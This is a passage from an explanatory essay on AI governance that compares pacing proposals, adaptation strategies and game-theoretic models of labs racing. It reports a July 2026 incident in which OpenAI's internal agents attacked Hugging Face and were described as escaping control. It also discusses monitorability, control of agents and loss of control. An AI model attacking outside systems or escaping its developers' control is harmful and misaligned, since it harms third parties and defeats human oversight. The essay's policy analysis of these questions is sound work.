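The wait is meant to stop each new model from immediately speeding up work on the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company needs 120 days to build a model with the help of the previous one, and that each model halves the time needed for its successor. The development times of 120, 60, 30, 15 days and so on add up to 120 ÷ (1 − ½) = 240 days, so in theory the company could build an unlimited number of generations in eight months. In practice, the speed of chips and experiments would limit the pace, but people might lose control of the process well before then.

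If developers have to wait 90 days before using each new model to work on its successor, a chain of models in which each helps build the next can grow by at most four models a year, however fast development becomes. With a 60-day wait the maximum is six, and with the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out it is 26. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a reactor's control rod "that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Safety research is exempt, so people can use the new model to study its weaknesses during the wait.

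The rule has gaps. Older models could keep working on the next generation during the wait, so development would slow but not stop. A developer might split one large improvement into several small ones, none of which counts as "much more capable". And the wait limits the number of generations but not how much capability can increase from one to the next.

A company that waited alone would give its rivals two or three months. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than "a few months" apart, as Ortutay reports, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A law would remove the disadvantage among American companies, but Chinese developers could continue. If each 90-day wait delayed development by the full 90 days, two to four waits would use up the American lead. This is a worst case, since other work would continue during a wait, but the risk explains why Amodei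 combines the law with tighter export controls.

### Thresholds in place of compute caps

The fifth principle is meant to address the size of the jumps by having a qualified agency set the capability thresholds. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, with good reason. As methods improve, the same amount of compute produces a stronger model, so a fixed cap would allow increasingly capable models.

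Before training begins, a regulator can learn how much compute a developer plans to use, but it can measure the model's capabilities only by testing it during or after training. To block a training run in time on the basis of capability, the regulator would have to rely on forecasts or test half-trained versions. If it waited for the finished model, the dangerous file would already exist and a thief could copy it.

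### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman's statement is based on a different worry. OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding", which is why the statement would limit how far AI may surpass people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people's abilities grow. OpenAI has found more capable models harder to monitor, so at the first capability threshold, the main test of a developer's safeguards would be monitorability, meaning how well people can keep track of what a model is doing.

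OpenAI's proposal is stricter in principle than Amodei's plan, which would let a developer with good enough safeguards continue indefinitely, but it asks for much less in practice. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI does not specify how the limits would be enforced or what governments would do. In 2023, Altman and colleagues had suggested capping the growth of frontier capability at an agreed annual rate, backed by an international authority with inspection powers. The new statement does not mention such an authority.

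OpenAI's preferred measure, perplexity, is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens that actually come next. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, while a better model that gives each a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. The idea builds on an essay of 22 November in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for shared measures of progress, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

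InfoCom reports that Pachocki acknowledges two weaknesses in perplexity scores. They are hard to compare between laboratories, presumably in part because different models split text into different tokens, and they miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second weakness seems worse for a safety limit, because a developer could stay within the permitted perplexity while its models became much better at hacking or AI research. Perplexity also doesn't measure how far a model exceeds human ability, which is what OpenAI wants to limit. The limit would therefore depend heavily on the other tests that OpenAI wants to use alongside perplexity.

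### Who would write the rules

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the scholar Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that AI's future isn't inevitable and that regulation can change what companies find profitable, but he objects to letting an AI company design the regulation. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his September essay, and Karpf argues that every proposal in it would benefit Anthropic, for instance by making rivals adopt tests that Anthropic already uses. Scientific American reported similar suspicions about an earlier Anthropic proposal for a pause, which came days after the company filed for a stock offering.

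Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have power because governments require banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. He predicts that an evaluator who works among Anthropic's staff for a fraction of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. He considers an evaluator whom Anthropic's backers pay as well as its staff hardly independent. He compares these evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal.

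Amodei's second essay addresses some of these concerns. He asks for mandatory rules and says nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He would let states pass stricter laws, and companies that complied with the federal law could still be sued for the harm they cause. Smaller companies would be exempt, so the law would do little to keep newcomers out until they reached the frontier.

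Anthropic's record is less clear. In 2025 Amodei opposed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, as Semafor's *CEO of Anthropic warns against AI deregulation* reported. But Diario TI mentions an Anthropic draft bill that became known in October 2026 and would have overridden state laws. It also cites Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who says the company's lobbying aims at minimal oversight.

Both sides can cite an early case of outside access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, even though Anthropic calls for a slower pace. However, Diario TI reports that Anthropic kept much of the evidence hidden for commercial reasons.

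Self-interest doesn't make Amodei's proposals wrong, but it is a good reason to judge the bill that Anthropic's lobbyists support rather than the essay. Karpf's objection to the evaluators would be much weaker if a public agency chose and paid them.

### Whether the regulator might fail

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never mentions aligning the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, quotes him as calling the regulator the plan's single point of failure.

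Amodei's proposal guards against a lax regulator by letting licensed outsiders do some of the testing, states set stricter rules, and courts still award damages. These measures would help little against a regulator that is too strict or corrupt, because state laws and lawsuits only add to the pressure on a company. An official could block a developer to favour a competitor or to punish the developer for its politics. Amodei wants the authorities to follow clear procedures, but he has published only an outline, so it is too early to tell how much protection they would give.

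### Whether pacing concedes too much

Advocates of a halt think Amodei has conceded the main point. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, writes that Amodei never explains why he believes careful companies can build AI safely, or how he would notice if he were wrong. Mowshowitz supports most of the proposed law but doubts that it would constrain companies, because they already test their models before release and those determined to game a risk report could do so. He accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework to satisfy a California law while relying on another in practice. He also says companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect.

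Amodei replies that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He believes the right choices can make the risk very small.

In principle, the two sides are closer than they sound. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, no developer could show adequate safeguards for a superintelligence, so an agency that applied Amodei's thresholds honestly would impose a halt. Likewise, a halt that ends once researchers can show it is safe to continue is a pacing rule with one very high threshold.

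When nobody is sure whether AI development is safe, a halt keeps it stopped until someone makes a convincing case for continuing. Under Amodei's testing principle, authorities can intervene only if they find an unacceptable risk, so a model whose dangers the tests miss goes ahead. A halt that lasts too long delays new medicines and other benefits that better AI might bring, but governments can end it, whereas they may not be able to recall a model that has escaped.

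## The case for adapting instead of containing

Amodei and the advocates of a halt disagree about when developers should stop, but both want safeguards to be ready before more capable models arrive. Other researchers doubt that governments need to win that race. They argue that AI helps or harms people mainly when somebody uses it, and that use spreads slowly, so society can prepare even if capabilities grow fast.

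In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call for more adaptation, by which they mean reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has already spread to a given extent. They want it to complement controls on development, which become less feasible as the number of developers grows. Some later writers would rely on adaptation much more heavily.

### AI as normal technology

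The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

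They divide the path from the laboratory to society into stages:

- Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models.
- Innovation is the development of products and applications that use those methods.
- Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use a product.
- Diffusion is the wider process through which adoption grows. It can require changes to firms, social norms and laws.

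Each stage can move only so fast. A program can learn chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades because developers could expand their road tests only as fast as safety allowed. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, and the benefits took nearly 40 years to appear in productivity figures. Hospitals have good reason to adopt predictive tools slowly. The software company Epic sold them a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in practice, and one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

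If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, rules need to keep up with how hospitals and banks use AI, not with the newest model's test scores, and the claim that technology outpaces governance rests on the wrong comparison. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they extend this argument to AI that improves itself. They argue that such a system cannot remove many of the limits on its power by improving its own design, because those limits lie outside the system.

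However, Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, and the claim that incentives will outpace containment is most plausible for military rivalry.

### How fast people are adopting AI

Millions of people can access a new model within a day, but Narayanan and Kapoor warn against confusing access with use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT introduced "thinking" models, which reason step by step before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. In 2024, about 12% of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier.

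More recent US Census Bureau figures show that the share of firms that reported using AI rose from 18% in late 2025 to 22% eight months later, on the same survey question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that rate, half of all firms would be using AI in a little under five years. That is faster than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but the survey measures adoption, which should come well before the full effects. A firm can answer yes without having changed much about how it works.

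Faster work doesn't always lead to more finished products either. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). This fits the idea of separate speed limits, since someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and find people who want it.

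These figures are good evidence about jobs and productivity, but much weaker evidence about the danger that worries MIRI or Amodei. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor's account with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation inside its laboratory. A company that uses AI to build better AI doesn't need hospitals or insurers to adopt anything. The Census Bureau could report the same 22% whether or not such a breakthrough was about to happen. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written from the *AI 2027* side, also rejects the premise that advanced AI would spread slowly once it existed.

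### Resilience against attackers

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that slow adoption doesn't delay attackers. A criminal can use a new capability without redesigning a factory or persuading a committee. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore base their case against restricting AI on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

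They prefer resilience to nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Governments could do that by licensing developers, restricting chip exports or banning open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone with the hardware can run and modify them. Narayanan and Kapoor have several objections:

- The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become more and more intrusive.
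- If many applications rely on a few approved models, one flaw can affect them all. In the 2000s, worms spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.
- If someone steals a model's weights, a society that relied on secrecy has few other defences.

Harmful requests to a model also often look the same as harmless ones. A marketer and a fraudster may both ask for a persuasive email, and the text may be identical. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training can stop the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the message. Likewise, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whether or not the customer had help from AI.

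The history of computer security offers some support for adapting. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automated tools, many of which anyone could download, have long found software flaws at a scale no human can match. Defenders used these tools to fix their own systems first. But the transition to an internet full of malicious software was painful, and at one stage teenagers could bring down major websites.

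Another problem with resilience is that defenders are usually organisations. If hospitals take years to adopt useful AI, they may also take years to adopt the defences they need against it. Slow adoption protects workers from sudden job losses, but it also leaves hospitals exposed for longer.

Governments have done little to speed this up. Narayanan and Kapoor think one reason is that resilience requires legislators, several agencies and thousands of local bodies to act, while a president acting alone can restrict a handful of companies. This weakens their case somewhat, because they fault nonproliferation for requiring unprecedented international coordination when their own alternative requires a great deal of coordination at home.

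Some of their proposals would also be hard to undo. They favour open models partly to prevent a few companies from controlling AI, but concede that these could make a superintelligence harder to contain. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course, but changing course would do little once people have downloaded the weights.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposes adapting to dangerous AI capabilities in the time before they become common. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) distinguishes policies with frontier targets, which concern the best models at any given time, from policies with fixed-capability targets, which concern a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid. Once somebody has achieved such an ability, it becomes cheaper to reproduce every year.

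Nuclear controls would face the same difficulty if bombs needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching a few large plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Toner therefore thinks governments cannot keep a fixed AI capability from terrorists indefinitely, though export controls might still limit who can build frontier models.

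She calls the time available an adaptation buffer. It starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when that capability is widely available. Defenders could use it to strengthen critical infrastructure, stockpile protective equipment and build the capacity to make vaccines quickly.

In a hypothetical example, researchers foresee a capability six months before frontier models have it, and open-weight models match it six months after that, which gives a buffer of 12 months. If hospitals need 24 months to replace their vulnerable software, they are exposed for a year. Earlier warnings and later open releases would each shorten that exposure, as would helping hospitals move faster. So Toner supports modest delays in publishing powerful models, and she disagrees with advocates of nonproliferation partly about how long the delay should last.

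The buffer between frontier capabilities and publicly available ones may be very short. Narayanan and Kapoor put it at a few months at most and treat this as a reason to invest in defence immediately, but it is also a reason to doubt that the defence will be ready. A few months is enough to fix a known flaw in a browser but not to rebuild the computer systems of every hospital. Toner adds that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, which might leave no buffer at all. She writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years.

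Defenders also need access to the best models during the buffer. Hugging Face could not use frontier models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, so it turned to Chinese ones, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The American models couldn't help because the Trump administration, to keep dangerous capabilities from attackers, had made the companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release.

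### Soft law

Adaptation also needs rules that can change quickly. Marchant, who helped describe the pacing problem, recommends soft law, meaning standards, codes of conduct and guidance that courts cannot enforce directly. He argues in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI* (2021) that soft law is easier to revise than legislation and can apply across borders. Governments set up many of these schemes, so soft law isn't just self-regulation.

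Soft law works best when breaking it has consequences. Leading scientific journals refuse to publish stem cell research that ignores agreed standards. Insurers can refuse to cover a company that disregards industry guidelines, and courts can treat an established code as the standard of reasonable care. But Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez examined 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure they delivered what they promised.

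Adam Thierer also favours soft law, mainly because he expects Congress to keep failing to legislate. His main example in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* (2022) is self-driving cars. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation considered approving the vehicles, and even their software updates, in advance. It instead published guidance, in numbered versions like software, with practices for manufacturers to consider. Thierer admits that nobody yet knew whether this would deliver both safety and innovation.

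Soft law can solve the problem of slow rules, but it does not necessarily change the incentives that lead companies to break them. Marchant notes that guidelines work less well when following them reduces profits. A journal editor cannot make a frontier developer's rivals wait while it runs safety tests. Thierer thinks binding restrictions or even bans may be justified for harms that are highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic. Advocates of a halt believe superintelligence could cause such harm, so they could accept his general case for soft law and still reject it for frontier AI.

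### Harm before release

The July attack is a difficult case for anyone who expects harm to come through gradual use. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was testing the models internally with reduced safeguards, and the one mainly responsible was a research model for internal use only, which no customer had adopted. Amodei's proposed law would cover internal use. According to a Lawfare commentary, rules focused on deployment miss some of the most serious future risks.

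Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving a model tasks inside a company is already a form of use, which the law can regulate. That is reasonable, but their argument is then much less reassuring, because a developer can put a new model to work on its own systems as soon as training ends, leaving no decades of diffusion in which to prepare.

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* responded to the incidents in September 2026. It blames OpenAI for inadequate precautions and says that known methods of controlling AI agents would have prevented the attack. It argues that companies should be liable for what their agents do, and it proposes standards for how AI companies organise themselves as a key way to pace frontier AI development. These standards could be soft law at first, with liability giving companies a reason to follow them.

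The response also suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their emphasis. A year earlier, they wrote that controlling AI without first aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They now describe the control of agents as an unsolved problem and are "cautiously optimistic" that it can keep pace with capabilities, given enough investment. This implies that safeguards do have to keep up with capabilities, at least inside the companies.

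### What would count for or against adaptation

Narayanan and Kapoor say their view concerns the effects of AI rather than its abilities, so neither a disappointing model nor a sudden breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. They describe their core thesis as almost tautological, which makes it hard to test as a whole, but some of the claims that depend on it are easier to check.

The claim that AI diffuses slowly would be hard to defend if firms and hospitals began handing consequential decisions to AI within months of a new capability, with little human oversight. How many hours people use AI, and for which tasks, would be better evidence than the number of accounts. The test of resilience is how much damage attackers do once open-weight models catch up. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for AI that could help novices make known pathogens, so people can already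 check whether governments have used the time to screen DNA orders and monitor disease.

Another escape by AI agents would matter more if the developer had used all the known controls, because Narayanan and Kapoor couldn't attribute it to negligence, as they can with the July attack.

Their 2025 essay also predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They don't think getting people to give a small sum to charity in an experiment tests the second prediction, since people often donate willingly. A fair test would have to persuade people to do something that seriously harms their interests, which makes it difficult to run ethically.

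Recursive self-improvement would be the most important evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They don't expect it to produce superintelligence, but they admit they are more likely to be wrong if it happens. *At a glance* lists two case studies from August 2026 as early evidence that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. If later agents can, the adoption figures may still look reassuring, because the first large effects would appear inside the AI labs.

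## Whether competitors gain by racing

Harm can begin inside an AI company, so safety depends heavily on whether companies would choose to hold back. Racing means developing as fast as possible, at some expense to safety, because a competitor might arrive first. Suleyman and Dafoe think competition leaves developers little choice but to race. Grace thinks a company that understood the danger would have no reason to. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when each view is right.

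### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each decides whether to pace or race without knowing the other's choice. A disaster leaves both with nothing.

- If both pace, each wins half the time and the risk of disaster is 5%. Each firm expects 0.95 × 0.5 × 100 = 47.5.
- If only one races, it wins 80% of the time and the risk is 15%. The racer expects 0.85 × 0.8 × 100 = 68, and the firm that paces expects 0.85 × 0.2 × 100 = 17.
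- If both race, each wins half the time and the risk is 30%. Each expects 0.7 × 0.5 × 100 = 35.

A firm does better by racing whether its rival paces (68 against 47.5) or races (35 against 17). So both race and get 35 each, although both would get 47.5 by pacing. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Grace thinks people assume too readily. Neither firm has misjudged its own interest, since each does better by racing even though both know that racing together makes a disaster six times as likely.

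Now suppose racing is much more dangerous, with a 50% risk of disaster if one firm races and 70% if both do.

| Firm's choice | Rival's choice | Firm's payoff, lower risks | Firm's payoff, higher risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Pace | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Race | Pace | 68 | 40 |
| Pace | Race | 17 | 10 |
| Race | Race | 35 | 15 |

With the higher risks, a firm whose rival paces no longer gains by racing, since it gets 47.5 by pacing and 40 by racing. Mutual pacing is therefore stable, meaning neither firm gains by changing course alone. Mutual racing is also stable, because a firm that slowed down alone would get 10 instead of 15. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each firm needs some confidence that the other will pace. With these numbers, pacing has the higher expected payoff for a firm that puts the chance of its rival pacing above 40%.

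One game changes to the other when the risk of racing alone passes about 41%. The danger must be greater still for pacing to be the better choice even against a rival that races. If racing alone carries a 50% risk, racing together would have to carry more than 80%. Grace's argument holds without trust or enforcement only when the danger is that high.

The two firms may also disagree about the risk, and one optimistic firm is enough to start a race. If one firm believes the lower figures, it will race regardless. The other may believe the higher figures and think a race will probably end in disaster, but it will still race if it expects its rival to.

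### The threat of racing later

Competitors usually meet more than once, which can make pacing worthwhile even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two firms play the lower-risk game endlessly, and each paces as long as the other does but races forever after any breach.

Let *δ* (the discount factor) be the value that a firm puts today on receiving 1 in the next round. Pacing forever is worth 47.5 ÷ (1 − *δ*). A firm that breaks the arrangement gets 68 once and 35 in every later round, which is worth 68 + 35*δ* ÷ (1 − *δ*). Pacing is at least as good if

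47.5 ≥ 68(1 − *δ*) + 35*δ*, or *δ* ≥ 20.5 ÷ 33 ≈ 0.62.

This requirement is harder to meet when rounds are longer. If a round lasts a year, the firm must discount the future by no more than about 61% a year, and almost any company is that patient. If it lasts five years, the limit is about 10% a year, and investors in risky companies often expect higher returns than that.

This highly simplified calculation assumes two identical firms that agree on the risks, choose between only two speeds, and immediately see each other's choices. It also assumes that a disaster wipes out only the current round's profits. If a disaster ended the game, the required discount factor would fall to about 0.50, because a firm that raced would also be risking its future profits.

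The most doubtful assumption is that a new prize comes up every round. If a company used recursive self-improvement to get permanently ahead, it would have won the only prize that mattered, and its rivals' threat to race next time would not deter it. Even where the threat works, it only keeps firms pacing themselves if they already are. Two firms that are already racing and expect each other to continue still have no reason to stop.

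### The number of rivals, and what they know

More than two companies build frontier AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman; Oxford report 2013, journal article 2016) models a race between any number of teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and some maximum, and then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster.

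The teams also feel some enmity towards one another, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each chooses a safety level equal to

maximum ability ÷ (enmity × number of teams),

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Once teams have started to cut corners, doubling their number halves their precautions.

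Armstrong and his co-authors also found that knowledge tends to make the race more dangerous. With a maximum ability of 2 and full enmity, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks. If every team's ability is public, a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

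Both results have exceptions. When enmity is low and taking risks helps a team a lot, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's ability than if each knows only its own. When each team knows only its own ability, and ability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams make the race safer because the weak teams that take risks are then unlikely to win.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, or at least to trust each other more. Mergers would put power over AI in fewer hands, a drawback their model leaves out.

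A newer model gives a similar result about the number of competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they compete to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical market size, they find, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. So, contrary to Grace's argument, even firms that understand the danger may race if the market is crowded enough.

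### Firms that can see each other and respond

In Armstrong's model, each team makes one choice and can't react to anyone else's. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other. Both advance at the same speed until they decide to stop, and stopping is final. The risk of disaster comes from pushing the frontier, so firms can keep selling what they have already built without adding to the risk.

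Suppose one firm has stopped and its rival is deciding whether to continue. If another month of work would raise the rival's profits by, say, 2% but carry a 3% risk of losing everything, the rival would do better to stop too. The first firm can work this out in advance. So once the risk is large enough, a firm that stops can expect the other to follow, and both stop. If the risk never grows large enough to outweigh the extra profit, both continue.

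Fudenberg and Koh also show that the two firms go at least as far as a monopolist would, but need not go further. If a rival's progress cuts a firm's profits by the same percentage however advanced the firm's own technology is, the two limits in the model coincide, and competitors that observe each other perfectly stop exactly where a monopolist would. That may still be far too late for everyone else, since a monopolist in this model counts only its own lost profits.

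Real companies can slow down without stopping for good. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), written after Amodei's September essay, models two firms that can choose any speed up to a maximum and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a constant, slower speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster may strike at any moment and end both firms' profits.

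The outcome depends on four quantities. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a share of the maximum speed, *α* the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *h* the average hazard that racing brings. Then:

- if *h* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not;
- if *h* is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, both are stable;
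- if *h* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not.

A firm that races instead of keeping pace with safety research goes faster by 1 − *g*. If both firms race, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because the rival's progress offsets part of the gain. When this extra growth outweighs the hazard, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together, and no threat or promise between them will get them to pace. But a firm that slows down alone gives up the full (1 − *g*)*α*, so there is a middle range in which both firms would rather pace together but neither wants to slow down first.

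In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this middle range, firms that start level each get 0.40 per unit of initial profit from pacing and 0.345 from racing. A firm with a small lead could slow down until its rival catches up, then start racing again if the rival hasn't slowed. This earns 0.340 against a rival that never slows, so the leader doesn't try it, though trying would cost only about 1.5% of its expected profits. The example is hypothetical, but it shows that a failed attempt at restraint need not be ruinous.

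Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research is faster, firms are more patient, or the hazard is greater. But if capabilities are already far ahead of safety, a pause means a long wait with no growth while existing systems stay dangerous. The leader may then prefer to keep racing, even if it would have been willing to pace a few years earlier. Amodei's case for pacing therefore depends partly on how far behind safety research already is.

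Both models are limited to two firms that know the hazard. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also assumes that safety research moves at the same speed whatever the firms spend on it, so spending more doesn't let them advance safely any faster.

### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

A threat to race in response to a breach deters a firm only if it expects its rival to notice. In the worked game, suppose a firm can cheat by racing for two rounds before its rival finds out. It collects 68 twice instead of once, and the discount factor needed to sustain pacing rises from 0.62 to the square root of 0.62, about 0.79. If the cheating stays hidden for four rounds, the required discount factor is about 0.89.

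Fudenberg and Koh get the same effect by assuming that a firm's progress becomes visible, and starts to earn money, only when it deploys a model. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed and deployment comes six months after development, a firm can secretly build a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Its rival can start racing as soon as it finds out, but the gap never closes if both move at maximum speed. Whatever the delay, pacing fails at low hazards and holds at high ones. At hazards in between, it holds only if the delay is short enough.

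The delay occurs in this industry, as the July attack involving OpenAI's unreleased model showed. Fudenberg and Koh argue that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an embedded evaluator.

This is consistent with the finding by Armstrong and his co-authors that knowledge makes races more dangerous, because the knowledge is of a different kind. Their teams learn who is ahead and have no agreement to keep, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival is keeping to the agreed pace and can respond. An evaluator with full access would learn both things, so it might be wise for evaluators to report publicly whether a company is within the limits and keep its exact position private.

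Being able to monitor a rival isn't always enough to prevent a race. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh also consider a firm that suspects its rival is reckless and will never stop. If trust is low, every stable outcome is a race that ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, an endless race between two rational firms becomes very unlikely. At moderate trust, better monitoring can at first discourage stopping. A firm that will quickly learn that its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for the rival to go first, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first makes sense again only once detection is fast enough.

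### Impatience, shared risk and the contest

Knowing why companies race would help, because the remedies differ. The economist Gan (2026) separates three causes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The first is impatience, a company's preference for earlier profits. The second is shared risk: a disaster at one company ruins them all, so each bears only part of the risk it creates. The third is the contest for commercial leadership, in which arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning.

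In Gan's model, three labs decide how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety research gets a fixed 5% of compute. Gan compares a race with what would happen if one of its causes disappeared, or if the labs adopted a common rule that maximised their joint profits.

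| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race with all three causes | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each lab counts all the risk it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The labs in the race accept another month's delay only if it cuts the total hazard over the whole period by at least 8.3 percentage points. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points of this, shared risk for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. Under the common rule, a cut of 0.25 points is enough.

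The contest and the shared-risk problem multiply each other's effects, so the contest's share of the added risk depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between the risk of the race and the risk under a common rule, while removing it second closes only 39%. The average is 65%, or 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

Gan stresses that these numbers illustrate a scenario and are not estimates. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research, which partly explains the contest's large share. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, no strength of contest can produce the assumed race.

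The common rule is also closer to a halt than to most proposals for pacing, since the labs stop nearly all capability research. They still reach the end of the period in under six years because the model assumes that their compute keeps doubling every six months, growing about 2,900-fold. Companies that could hardly use new chips for research might buy far fewer of them. A milder rule that delays the end of the period by at most 12 months would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

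Gan finds that if one of the three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06% of compute, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This is more encouraging than the usual objection to going first, which is that rivals will speed up to take advantage. The reduction in risk is only about a quarter of what a common rule achieves, but it is still meaningful. With a smaller prize, however, the rivals might speed up in response to a small slowdown.

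In the model, increasing the number of labs from two to four cuts the time taken from about 28 months to under 15 and raises the risk from 53% to 81%.

Safety work alone reduces the risk less than one might hope. If every lab had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, the labs would put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would still be about 54%. Gan therefore doubts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September, will slow the race. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but lets each company decide how fast to develop AI.

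Gan finds one other way to end the race, which is for every lab to publish all its capability findings immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, publication is late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read it too. The catastrophe in this model is a loss of control by the developers themselves, but anyone who worries about attackers has good reason not to publish everything.

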